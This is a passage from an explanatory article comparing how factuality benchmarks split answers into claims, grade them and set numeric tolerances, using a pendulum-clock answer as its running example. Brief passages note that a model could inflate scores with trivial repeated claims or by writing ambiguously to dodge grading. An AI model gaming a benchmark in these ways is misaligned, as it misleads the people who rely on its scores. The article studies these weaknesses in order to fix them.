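In OpenAI's method, a fault in a claim counts only if the original answer has it too, because o3 may change the wording when it lists the claims in the first step. If a chatbot writes "about two seconds" and o3 lists the claim as "two seconds", the grader should not penalize the missing "about". To mark a claim false, the grader must explain how the evidence contradicts both the listed claim and the original answer. The grader can still mark a claim false by reading the chatbot's own words strictly.

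A second explicit allowance applies when OpenAI tests a model without web access. The grader must then ignore statements such as the claim that "no reliable information is available" online about a topic, even if they are false. So a developer can write an exception into a prompt for a problem it knows about in advance, and a sentence about rounded numbers would be no harder to add.

OpenAI uses a different grader for prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations, and people agreed with it 75% of the time. Both the major and minor errors it finds count towards the share of claims with errors, but only major errors count towards the share of responses with at least one error. If the grader classed "two seconds" as a minor error, only the first figure would rise. OpenAI does not define "major" and "minor" in the card, so it is hard to know whether (c) would be a minor error, a major one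 or no error.

The per-answer rate in the GPT-6 Astra system card counts any error, so a response with a minor error could fail there but pass under the GPT-5 rule. The newer test also uses conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, so readers can learn little about which model is more accurate by comparing the two rates.

### Missing evidence and outside knowledge

OpenAI's "unsure" combines claims that are ambiguous with claims that nobody can check. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, are more careful about the second kind. They had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and used another model to check claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. The possible verdicts are:

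- "supported", if the evidence states the claim or the claim follows directly from it
- "refuted", if the evidence contains a statement that is logically incompatible with the claim
- "insufficient", if the evidence is silent or covers the claim only partially.

Saeed and Razniewski do not treat missing evidence as refuting a claim. If an article dates a school to 1920 and the evidence gives only the school's location, the verdict is "insufficient". They enforce this rule with software that looks for phrases such as "does not mention" in the grader's explanation and changes "refuted" to "insufficient" when it finds one. The software changed the verdict on 2.3% of the claims that the grader had at first marked "refuted".

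The rule for claims with insufficient evidence makes a great difference. For articles by gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the grader refuted 1.2% of claims and found insufficient evidence for 30.5%. A benchmark with only two labels, like that of Min and colleagues, would label both groups, 31.7% of claims, "not supported".

But there is evidence on the pendulum claims. A web page that gives the period as "about two seconds" supports (d), while one that gives 2.006 seconds refutes it on a strict reading, so the verdict could depend on which page the search returned. Claim (c) is more likely to be judged false, because any page that mentions the width of the swing contradicts the word "only".

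The prompt gives conflicting guidance on (f). A page about clocks that compensate for temperature is logically compatible with the claim that pendulum clocks generally run slow in summer, which is a reason not to mark (f) "refuted". However, the grader must also give a reason for each refuted claim, and one of the listed reasons is that the claim is partly correct but overstated. A grader who sees that option may well use it for (f), and perhaps for (e) too.

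The extraction step can also remove hedged claims before they are graded. Saeed and Razniewski tell the extraction model to skip opinions, vague statements and hedged language. If an article says that pendulum clocks "often" run slow in summer, the claim may never reach the grader. The score for truth is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims checked, so the skipped claim would not affect the score, while the same claim without "often" could raise or lower it.

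*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether summaries are faithful to their source documents, has separate labels for the two kinds of doubt. A summary sentence is "Out-Dependent" if it follows from the source document only with the help of outside knowledge. In one example, the document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus has six green jackets, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader has to know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket.

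"Ambiguous" sentences deserve different labels on different readings. One summary says that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The protests did take place in 2007, but the document gives no such date for the move. Two graduate students annotated 2,044 sentences and put them in these groups:

| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Faithful | 76% |
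| Unfaithful | 14% |
| Out-Dependent | 8% |
| Ambiguous | under 1% |

The low figure for ambiguity may not apply to other kinds of text. Ding and colleagues' examples come from news stories, which contain few idealized statements. An explanation of a pendulum clock could have several in a paragraph.

The label for each pendulum claim would depend on the document. If a chatbot summarizes a school textbook that says the period depends only on length, (c) is faithful, regardless of how widely real pendulums swing. If the textbook explains how heat affects the rod but never mentions the seasons, (f) is Out-Dependent, because the reader has to supply the fact that summers are warm.

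Claim (d) is harder to judge if the textbook gives 2.006 seconds. Ding and colleagues define faithfulness by logical implication, and 2.006 does not imply 2. But they treat knowledge of how people use language as part of every document rather than as outside knowledge. A grader could argue that this includes knowing that people round numbers, which would make "two seconds" faithful.

### Filtering out questions in advance

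Another way to avoid these decisions is to drop the questions that raise them, as the SimpleQA team did. For *HalluScore*, an Arabic benchmark of 827 questions, Alansari and Luqman (2026) discarded any question that was open to several interpretations or had conflicting answers in reliable sources. They also removed the category of law, because laws differ between countries and questions about them would often have no single correct answer. They would probably also have discarded a question about whether pendulum clocks run slow in summer.

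They did keep "Which side of the road should you drive on?", which also depends on the country. They classify it as a question designed to confuse, so they want to test how the model handles the missing scope. A good answer presumably points out that the question needs to specify a place.

People graded the answers of 17 models. Alansari and Luqman use the term "partial hallucination" for an answer that addresses the main question but adds made-up facts, and they class such answers as non-hallucinated. This rule would suit the pupil's answer, which explains the clock well enough but gets Huygens's nationality wrong. It avoids failing a useful explanation over a side issue, but it doesn't help with (c) to (f), which make up the explanation itself.

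Each question also comes with a short explanation of the reference answer, partly to help machine graders. Alansari and Luqman had Gemini 2.5 Flash write these explanations, then checked them by hand. Their prompt forbids the model to "question, hedge, or qualify the answer". If the reference answer were that a pendulum's period depends on its length, the explanation would not mention that this is a simplification, and a grader might reject a better answer that also mentioned the width of the swing.

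### One paper, two standards

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use two grading prompts with very different standards in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They trained seven language models on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and swapped the two whenever the preferred answer was hallucinated and the other was factual. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided which training answers were hallucinated and also graded the trained models.

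For the final test, the grader scores how "factually reasonable" an answer is from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the line "You are NOT a harsh critic" and a question about "clearly false claims". An answer counts as a hallucination if it scores below 5. Scores of 4 and 5 share a band on the scale, for noticeable problems, but only a 4 counts as a hallucination. The pupil's answer would probably get at least 6, for "generally factual", despite the error about Huygens, so it would add nothing to the hallucination rate.

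For the training labels, the same model must act as an "extremely strict factuality judge". It must pass only answers that are "fully factual and precise", and fail any that contain a factual error or are vague, incomplete or unverifiable. The pupil's answer would fail even if Huygens's nationality were corrected, because "two seconds" is not precise and "in summer" leaves out the conditions.

The table shows how graders following each set of instructions would probably treat the borderline claims. Chaduvula and colleagues have graders judge whole answers, so for their instructions the table shows whether each claim alone would make an answer fail.

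| Instructions | (c) Period depends only on length | (d) Two seconds | (e) Rods lengthen | (f) Slow in summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | undecided | true | undecided | false |
| Evans and colleagues, early threshold | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| OpenAI, public benchmarks | unsure, if the grader notices both readings | unsure, if the grader notices both readings | unsure, if the grader notices both readings | unsure, if the grader notices both readings |
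| Saeed and Razniewski | refuted, if the evidence mentions the width of the swing | depends on the page found | supported, unless the grader calls it overstated | undecided |
| Chaduvula and colleagues, final test | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Chaduvula and colleagues, training labels | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The two clearest instructions, both from Chaduvula and colleagues, give opposite results for all four claims. In their best-known comparison, training cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4% of answers, as measured by the lenient grader. Training on the strict labels might also have taught the model to stop rounding numbers or to attach conditions to every general statement. The lenient grader's scores would probably not show this, because it would have passed the rounded numbers anyway.

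## What happens to context when an answer is split into single claims?

Claim (c), that a pendulum's period depends only on its length, looks like a simplification by the chatbot. But the chatbot may never have written it. Suppose its answer contained this sentence:

"For small swings, and ignoring friction, a pendulum's period depends only on its length."

A chatbot may write a sentence about pendulums that states the conditions under which it holds. But when a language model splits the sentence into single facts, one of them can easily be the bare claim "A pendulum's period depends only on its length." A grader who sees only that claim, and finds a web page explaining that wide swings take longer, will mark it false. The hallucination rate then includes an error that the chatbot took care to avoid.

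### From FACTSCORE to VERISCORE

Min and colleagues split answers into claims because a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, as 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies did. Earlier researchers had either added a label for partial support, which graders could interpret differently, or failed a whole sentence for one unsupported detail. FACTSCORE instead grades "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, splits each biography into atomic facts, and in the human-graded version people correct the list. In the automated version, software retrieves relevant Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true or false. The share of claims that Wikipedia supports is the answer's factual precision.

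The human graders could also label a claim irrelevant. Some irrelevant claims made sense only as a follow-up to an earlier, unsupported claim, so even in biographies the claims are not always independent. Irrelevant claims stay in the score's denominator. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and by Min and colleagues' label counts it would have scored 64.5% if irrelevant claims were excluded.

The pendulum sentence's score depends on how it is split. If the decomposer leaves it whole and the source supports it, the sentence scores 100%. The decomposer might instead split it into "A pendulum has a period", "A pendulum's period depends on its length" and "A pendulum's period depends only on its length". If the grader accepts the first two but rejects the last, the sentence scores 67%.

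FACTSCORE also leaves pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game". Jerry Wei and others tried to fix this in SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024), which extracts claims, rewrites vague references, and then drops claims irrelevant to the question. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found several problems with SAFE: it kept FACTSCORE's extraction prompt almost unchanged, its relevance check threw out some claims worth checking, and it took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4.

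SAFE also extracted nearly everything as claims, including "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". A single assertion can count several times because the extracted claims can overlap. One sentence about Longwood House produced four: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world.

VERISCORE drops the separate rewriting step. The model that extracts the claims receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the question if there was one. It is told to extract only checkable claims, each describing a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers". A grader then searches Google and marks a claim as supported only if the results support every part of it.

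Song and colleagues also adopted SAFE's way of rewarding answers that contain enough information. If S is the number of supported claims, P the share of claims that are supported, and K the median number of claims in the models' answers, then

R = min(S ÷ K, 1)

score = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If K is 12, an answer with six supported claims out of eight has a precision (P) of 0.75 and a recall (R) of 0.5, so it scores 0.6. FACTSCORE would give it 0.75.

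Three people compared VERISCORE's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VERISCORE's in 334 of 360 judgments. They were looking for lists with plenty of checkable content and little uncheckable content, so their preference is little evidence of whether the claims keep their conditions. VERISCORE's definition of a checkable claim mentions modifiers of time and place, and relative clauses, but not conditions. A model that follows it could reasonably treat a condition such as "for small swings" as necessary or leave it out.

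### Why losing a condition is worse than losing a detail

Splitting a sentence into single claims always leaves some of its words out of each claim, but this is usually harmless. For example, dropping the date from "Huygens invented the pendulum clock in 1656" leaves a weaker claim, which must be true if the original is.

Dropping "for small swings" has the opposite effect. It leaves a stronger claim about swings of every size, which can be false even though the original is true. The same happens with "in most countries", "in adults" or "at sea level".

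Biographies mostly describe particular events and their details, so a method can work well on them and still fail on explanations. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It tested three decomposition methods on biographies and on 200 answers from LongFact, which also asks about abstract concepts, and used a language model to judge whether each claim followed from the source text.

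| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| VERISCORE | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| TriQua | 99.6% | 98.5% |

RefChecker reduces every claim to a subject, a relation and an object, which leaves no obvious place for a condition. A second model, used as a judge, also rated RefChecker's claims much less faithful on LongFact. Unfaithful claims include those with any change of meaning, not just a lost condition, and Liu and colleagues warn that the automatic judgments are noisy. Even so, a 3% failure rate across VERISCORE's 10,686 LongFact claims means more than 300 claims that the answers did not make.

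Splitting a sentence can also remove other relationships between its parts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct. A decomposer that extracts "Impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct" turns a claim about history into an opinion.

The definition of an atomic claim in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) would prevent this. An atomic claim must be impossible to split further without losing meaning, and it must contain enough information to rule out any inconsistency with the original. By this definition, the pendulum sentence is already a single claim, despite its length.

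The definition is hard for language models to apply. Zhang and colleagues had people split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims, then had language models do the same. With three worked examples in the prompt, the best model scored 44 out of 100 for matching the human lists by meaning. A model trained on 350 of the answers scored 66. All these models are now old, and some mismatches were probably harmless differences in wording.

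### One set of biographies, many scores

A decomposition method can affect the score even if its claims are faithful. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner et al., 2024) pointed this out and proposed measuring a method's quality by the average number of claims per passage that the original text supports. Huang objects in *DecMetrics* (2025) that a method could do well on this measure by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly.

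The clearest numbers come from a follow-up, *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024). They took the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models and changed only how they split, rewrote and checked the claims, using the same small model as the grader throughout.

| Claims to check | Context shown to the grader | Average score | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
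| Split only | none | 33.0% | 43 |
| Split only | original sentence | 41.5% | 43 |
| Split, then rewritten | none | 46.0% | 43 |
| Sentence rewritten, then split | none | 44.6% | 45 |
| Sentence rewritten, then split | rewritten sentence | 61.5% | 45 |

For the same text, the hallucination rate per claim would be 67% with the first method and 38.5% with the last. Unfaithful splitting explains little of the gap, because about 96% of the claims followed from the original sentences under every method.

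The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because the claims are identical. Giving the grader the original sentence raised the score by 8.5 points. Much of this is probably an improvement in accuracy, since the sentence helps explain claims such as "He was a director". But some of the increase could be error, because a small model may also be more likely to accept a claim when a confident sentence repeats it.

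### Trivial and repeated claims

Splitting also makes it easy to inflate a score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a chatbot asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score for factual precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could easily score above 80%.

Their remedy, CORE, selects some of the claims before the grader checks them. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, and it gives each claim a weight:

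weight = −log(probability of the claim, given that some platitude is true)

The platitudes are statements such as "Biden is a person", which are true of anyone with a biography. A claim that is almost certain given a platitude gets a weight near zero, while a surprising claim gets a large one. CORE then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight.

CORE works well for padding but could make the pendulum problem worse. Suppose a decomposer produces both the conditional sentence and the bare claim. The bare claim implies the conditional one, so CORE can keep only one of them. The bare claim is stronger and so less probable, which gives it the larger weight. CORE would therefore tend to keep the bare claim, even though the chatbot wrote the conditional one.

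As a safeguard, CORE requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the text they came from. A minimum of 100% excludes the bare claim, but a lower one could allow it.

Padding had little effect on the biographies' scores in Wanner and colleagues' comparison. When they applied CORE to the claims in the first row of the table, the number per biography fell from 43 to 24, but the average score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. Padding is mainly a danger when developers train models to score well.

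### When rewriting adds too much

Decontextualization can put missing information back, but the rewriter has to decide how much. In *Molecular Facts* (2024), Gunjal and Durrett tried to make each claim understandable by itself while adding as little as possible. Wanner and colleagues describe the method as two prompts to a language model, the first to find anything ambiguous in a sentence and the second to rewrite the sentence accordingly. Gunjal and Durrett developed it for biographies of people who share a name.

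Decontextualization handles lost conditions less well than unclear references. "A pendulum's period depends only on its length" contains no pronoun or ambiguous name, and anyone can understand and check it without further context. A rewriter that looks for unclear references would find nothing to change. The claim therefore passes the usual test for decontextualization, even though losing its condition has made it different from what the chatbot claimed.

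Adding too much context can make a true claim false. In an example from Wanner and colleagues, Quentin Tarantino is described in a text as one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting the text produces "He was a director", which is true. Rewriting that claim to restore its context produces "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. The grader was supposed to check his profession but now has to check the decade as well.

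If a rewriter adds the same wrong detail to several claims, that one mistake can make all of them false. DNDSCORE addresses this by giving the grader both versions of each claim. The grader must check the short version and use the rewritten one only to understand it. This should help with the Tarantino example. It is less certain to help with the pendulum example, because a grader who follows the instructions literally could read the conditions in the rewritten version and still reject the short one.

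Rewriters can also introduce errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a true sentence about Harrison Ford's parents, a former radio actress and an advertising executive. VERISCORE's method produced the claim that "Harrison Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy", and the sentence was judged not supported.

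A rewriter can also hide errors. In Huang's example, a chatbot makes a false claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty, and the decomposer changes it to "Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949", which is true. Similarly, if the chatbot wrote the bare claim about the pendulum, a rewriter might add "for small swings" from background knowledge of physics, and the grader would credit the chatbot with a qualification it never made.

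### One wrong modifier

Keeping every modifier in the claim also has a drawback. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VERISCORE would keep this as one claim, so a wrong year would make it count as unsupported, even if the population figure were right.

TriQua, their alternative, separates a core claim from its qualifiers but keeps them attached. The sentence about France has three units:

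- France has a population of 64.5 million
- time: 2026
- excluding: overseas departments

The grader sees everything together and marks which units are wrong. If only the year is wrong, the sentence gets two-thirds of a point instead of zero.

On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores were consistently but only slightly closer to human scores than VERISCORE's. TriQua's differed from human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model used, and VERISCORE's by 8.7 to 9.0 points.

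Partial credit makes sense when a qualifier adds a detail, but less so when the qualifier determines what the sentence is about. The sentence "For wide swings, a pendulum's period depends only on its length" is false, but TriQua still gives it half a point for its core claim if the grader flags only "wide swings".

### Checking whether the conditions survived

Some researchers test the claims themselves before anyone checks them against evidence. Huang's DecMetrics has three measures:

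- Completeness is the probability, according to a trained model, that the claims taken together support the original text.
- Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports.
- Semantic entropy is higher when there are many claims that do not overlap.

The three measures counteract each other. A decomposer that returns the original text unchanged scores perfectly on the first two but zero on semantic entropy.

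The correctness measure should flag the bare pendulum claim, because the conditional sentence does not support it. The completeness measure may not, since the bare claim implies the original. But the model that measures correctness was trained on easy examples. Huang created the unfaithful claims by pairing a text with claims from elsewhere in the collection, not by removing a condition. The model was 99% accurate on similar test data but only 72% accurate on MultiNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the four existing models Huang tested scored between 81% and 94%. It might therefore fail to flag a claim that omits "for small swings".

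Magomere and colleagues trained a small language model to split sentences into claims in four steps. The model checks whether a sentence contains anything to verify, rewrites it so that it can stand alone, lists the relationships between its parts, and then extracts the claims. The claims must preserve these relationships, which include cause, time, comparison and condition ("If X, then Y").

During training, a second language model scored each claim against a checklist. A claim got nothing unless it was a single checkable sentence. After that, the weights were:

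| Question about the claim | Weight |
|---|---|
| Could a reader use it alone to find the right evidence? | 0.40 |
| Does it name people, things and events explicitly? | 0.30 |
| Does it include any necessary time, condition, scope or place? | 0.15 |
| Does it avoid adding information? | 0.15 |

The third question is the one that matters for the pendulum sentence, but it has little effect on the score. A bare claim that fails only this question still scores 0.85 out of 1, so the training rewards the model much more for naming things clearly than for keeping conditions.

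Magomere and colleagues tested the method on six sets of answers with known verdicts, using a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported text. The method scored 71.8 overall, somewhat better than VERISCORE's prompt (69.8) and FACTSCORE's (65.5). It produced an average of 8 claims per text, compared with 23 for FACTSCORE's prompt. Adding the checklist to the rest of the training improved the score by 1 to 1.5 points on the two sets where they tested this, but they did not test the question about conditions separately.

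Their model also returns "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of a claim when a sentence has several reasonable meanings and the surrounding text doesn't settle which is right. Claimify, a method that Metropolitansky and Larson published in 2025, has a separate step for resolving ambiguity and likewise leaves out sentences it can't resolve.

Refusing is better than guessing, but it removes the sentence from both the numerator and the denominator of the hallucination rate, so a chatbot could improve its score by being ambiguous whenever it is likely to be wrong. A benchmark that allows refusals should report how many there were. The bare pendulum claim would probably not trigger a refusal, because the original sentence is clear.

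### Splitting fewer sentences

All these repairs would be unnecessary if graders could check longer passages reliably. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu et al., 2025) found that splitting an answer into claims can make verification worse. Liu and colleagues report that the paper identified four common faults: missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning. When claims are short and the grader is strong, errors from splitting can outweigh the benefits.

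Grading errors add up because a text usually fails if any of its claims fails. If a grader wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, it will wrongly reject about 14% of true sentences split into five claims.

Liu and colleagues got a similar result in 2026, although they were promoting a decomposition method. They used short claims that came with the evidence needed to check them. A large language model scored 86.2 out of 100 when it checked each claim whole, and between 81.1 and 85.9 with three methods of splitting. A smaller model scored 87.6 without splitting and at most 83.5 with it. The test somewhat favours whole claims because the grader did not have to search for evidence, and searching for one small fact may find a better page than searching for a long sentence.

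Long sentences still need some splitting. If a chatbot writes that Huygens, a French scientist, invented the pendulum clock in 1656, a single verdict of "false" hides that only his nationality is wrong. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits only complicated sentences. Its software maps the links between the people, things and dates in a sentence. If the links form short chains and everything is connected, the grader checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, using the full sentence as context.

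The comparison used 2,468 sentences that all the methods had covered. It measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each type of verdict. ElementCheck scored 57% and VERISCORE 52% when the grader had to distinguish supported, refuted and unverifiable sentences. When refuted and unverifiable counted as one verdict, the methods were about equal, at 74%. Keeping sentences whole did not reduce accuracy here, and it took fewer calls to a language model, with ElementCheck making 26 per answer, VERISCORE 45 and SAFE 125.

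The pendulum sentence would probably count as simple and stay whole, which is the right result. A more direct rule would be to split a sentence only if each resulting claim follows from it. This would let a decomposer separate Huygens's nationality from his invention while keeping "for small swings" attached to the claim it qualifies.

Evidence can lose its conditions too. A search result may quote a textbook's statement that a pendulum's period depends only on length, but omit the paragraph about small swings. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a method that collects evidence on who, what, when, where, why and how, then re-scores each piece against the full claim instead of a fragment. The method has a separate label for evidence that seems to support a claim but would no longer do so once "missing conditions" or other context were considered. This doesn't solve the problem, because the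 grader still has to detect that something is missing.

Even a whole sentence can leave out an assumption that its claim depends on. A chatbot might write, "Let's assume that the swings are small and there is no friction," and state several sentences later that a pendulum's period depends only on its length. VERISCORE's decomposer uses the three preceding sentences and Magomere and colleagues' uses only two, so both could miss the assumption. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly handles context that spans sentences.

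In such cases, it is safest to show the grader the full answer and, as in OpenAI's prompt, to count a fault in a claim only if the full answer contains it too. The grader then has to judge how much of the answer a condition covers. An assumption at the start of an explanation plausibly covers all of it, but a general warning that "some of this is simplified" should not excuse every false statement that follows.

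## How close must an approximate number be?

Claim (d), that a one-metre pendulum takes two seconds to swing there and back, is the only borderline claim in the pupil's answer that a grader could settle by arithmetic. The true period is about 2.006 seconds, so the claim is off by 0.3%, and the grader only needs to know how large an error to allow. Benchmark designers have chosen tolerances from almost nothing to 15%, and (d) fails under some of them.

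### What a round number implies

A road sign near Zurich airport warns drivers of a stop sign 103 metres ahead. In *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* (2007), Krifka asks why visitors find this ridiculously precise, when nobody would notice a sign that said 100 metres. His explanation is that speakers prefer short expressions and hearers know this. A hearer who is told a whole number between 1 and 100 may not know whether the speaker is being exact or allowing about 10% either way.

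1. If the speaker says "thirty-eight", the hearer can rule out the rough reading. A speaker who meant "roughly 38" would have said "forty", which is shorter and would have done just as well.
2. If the speaker says "forty", both readings remain possible.
3. The rough reading is then the safer guess, because the true number is much more likely to lie somewhere between 36 and 44 than to be exactly 40.

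How approximate a number sounds depends on more than the length of the expression. "Forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds rougher, which Krifka explains by speakers' additional preference for familiar units such as three quarters of an hour. Context can also override the preference for approximate readings. A teacher who asks for the sum of 13 and 26 wants an exact answer, and someone selling a car for one thousand euros will not accept a little less just because the number is round.

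The same reasoning applies to decimals. Someone who meant "roughly two" had no reason to write "2.00 seconds", so the extra digits imply accuracy to a hundredth of a second. The period is 2.01 seconds to that accuracy, so "2.00 seconds" is wrong, although the numerically equal "two seconds" is a fair rough figure.

Readers may not reason this way. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, compared round and non-round numbers in four experiments. Participants recognized that speakers have more licence to be imprecise with round numbers, but still took the round numbers to be exact. The experiments used counts, however, and Katzir and Ariel note that other researchers consider measurements less precise than counts. "Two seconds" is a measurement, so Krifka could still be right about it.

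Language models have shown the opposite of Krifka's pattern. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) tested how people and models interpret prices such as $50 and $51. People were slightly more inclined to read the non-round prices as exact, while the models strongly favoured reading the round ones as exact. Newer models may do better, but this is a reason not to let a machine grader judge rounding without explicit rules.

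Designers can build the tolerance into the checker instead. *TabVer* (2024), a system that checks claims against tables, borrows Lasersohn's idea of a halo. It can accept "100" when the table gives 101, but not in contexts that require exactness, such as a scientific article.

### The last significant figure

About 15% of the reference answers in SimpleQA are numbers. Wei and colleagues' grading prompt requires an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. In their example, the reference answer for a paper's citation count is "120k". Answers of 115k and 124k are correct because they round to 120k, while 113k and 100k are incorrect.

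The tolerance this allows, as a share of the reference answer, is

tolerance = half the place value of the last significant figure ÷ reference answer

For 120k, the last significant figure is in the ten thousands, so the tolerance is 5,000 ÷ 120,000, or about 4%. Another SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, with a reference answer of 8,282. The tolerance there is 0.5 ÷ 8,282, or 0.006%, which is nearly 700 times stricter. It would have been 0.6% if the question writer had rounded the figure to 8,300, and about 6% if they had rounded it to 8,000. Under this rule, the tolerance depends on how precisely the reference answer was written, regardless of what the number is for.

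The significant-figures rule is also unclear for numbers that end in zeros. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) includes a grading prompt that still uses the rule and gives 100.2 million as an example of a correct answer when the reference is 100 million. An answer of 104 million would also be correct if only the 1 is significant, but not if the zeros are significant too. The prompt sensibly exempts version numbers, section numbers and other identifiers, since a section number that is slightly off refers to a different section.

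Wei and colleagues' prompt also contradicts itself. It requires numbers to match to the last significant figure, but one of its examples counts "1.75" as correct for a person whose height is 1.73 metres. The example is meant to teach the machine grader not to insist on units.

Claim (d) passes if the reference answer is "2.0 seconds" and fails if it is "2.01" or "2.006". With "2.006" as the reference, the rule would even reject a correct calculation for the equator, where gravity is slightly weaker and the period is about 2.009 seconds.

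Reversing the rule might fix it. The grader would then round the reference to the precision of the model's answer. This fits Krifka's account, since "two seconds" would pass and "2.00 seconds" would fail. But it would reward vague answers, such as "10,000 UN Volunteers", which is right only to the nearest ten thousand, so each question would need a minimum precision.

### A range for each question

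*SimpleQA Verified*, made by Google researchers in September 2025, dropped the significant-figure rule. The researchers had run the original grader ten times on each answer, at a setting that made its output more random, and read the answers whose grades varied most. Roughly correct numbers were a recurring problem. For example, the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars per hour by 1913, according to the reference answer, and a model had answered three per minute, or 180 per hour.

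Their solution was to write an acceptable range into the numeric reference answers. The one for UN Volunteers became 8,282 with a range of 8,199 to 8,365, so a model that answered 8,333 went from incorrect to correct. They chose the range according to the kind of number:

| Kind of number | Tolerance | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature, such as mathematical constants | none | 89 | 44% |
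| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000, such as lengths, areas and votes | about 1% | 84 | 42% |
| Very large quantities, generally over 10,000, such as national budgets | about 5% | 12 | 6% |
| Identifiers, codes and errors in the data | excluded | 16 | 8% |

This change raised the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini attempted almost every question, so the gain is about 20 more correct answers, or roughly a tenth of the numeric questions. On the finished benchmark, Gemini led GPT-5, the next-best model, by 3.3 points.

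Setting a range for each question also avoids percentage tolerances, which make no sense for quantities with an arbitrary zero. The reference answer for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, is 33.7738 degrees, with a range that spans less than five kilometres on the ground. A tolerance of 1% would have allowed an error of about 36 kilometres in either direction, but almost no error for a city close to the Greenwich meridian, where longitude is zero.

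The size bands are cruder. The tolerance jumps from about 100 for a quantity of 9,999 to about 500 for one of 10,001. Claim (d) doesn't fit any band neatly, because the period is a continuous measurement, like the quantities in the 1% band, but is much smaller than 51. With a 1% tolerance, the range would run from 1.986 to 2.026 seconds and "two seconds" would pass.

### "Exact" and "around"

One of the questions asks for "the exact number of visitors who visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018". The reference answer is 2,111,578. Because the number is so large, any answer within 5% of it, from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, is accepted, so a model can be off by more than 100,000 visitors and still be correct.

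The researchers' example answer was only 46 visitors short, which hardly matters to anyone. But the model had called 2,111,532 the exact number and attributed it to official figures. On Lasersohn's account, "exact" shrinks the error that people can ignore, and on Krifka's, a speaker who gives a seven-digit number implies that they know all seven digits. "About 2.1 million" would have been true. The accepted range makes sense as a test of whether the model knows roughly how popular the castle is, but it lets through a small falsehood that one might expect a hallucination benchmark to catch.

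Under both versions of the prompt, a model can avoid being marked incorrect by adding the word "around". When the reference answer is 120k, "100k" is marked incorrect, but "around 100k" is marked not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

This has some merit, since "around" doesn't specify how wide the range is and 120k could lie inside it. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) treats the listener as weighing the different ranges a speaker might mean by "around". That listener still learns something from "around 100k", because they should then think 120k much more likely than 500k. An answer of "around 100k" is therefore an attempt, and a fairly informative one.

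Neither prompt includes instructions for grading "around 120k". If a grader applied the example to every use of "around" or "about", it would mark "two seconds" correct and "about two seconds" not attempted, so the model would lose credit for the more careful wording.

### Fixed percentages

Two benchmarks from 2026 use a single percentage for all their numeric answers. Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), in *NuclearQAv2*, test knowledge of nuclear engineering and accept any number that satisfies

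|answer − reference answer| ÷ |reference answer| ≤ 0.15

The 206 numeric questions come from textbook exercises, and the stated reason for the tolerance is that rounding and slightly different constants can change the result. One question asks how much natural uranium it takes to produce enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235. The reference answer is 200 kg, so anything from 170 to 230 kg counts as correct.

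A wide range suits this question because the answer depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question doesn't specify. For fuel enriched to 3%, about 183 kg and 219 kg are both good answers, because the standard formula gives the first if the waste contains 0.2% uranium-235 and the second if it contains 0.3%.

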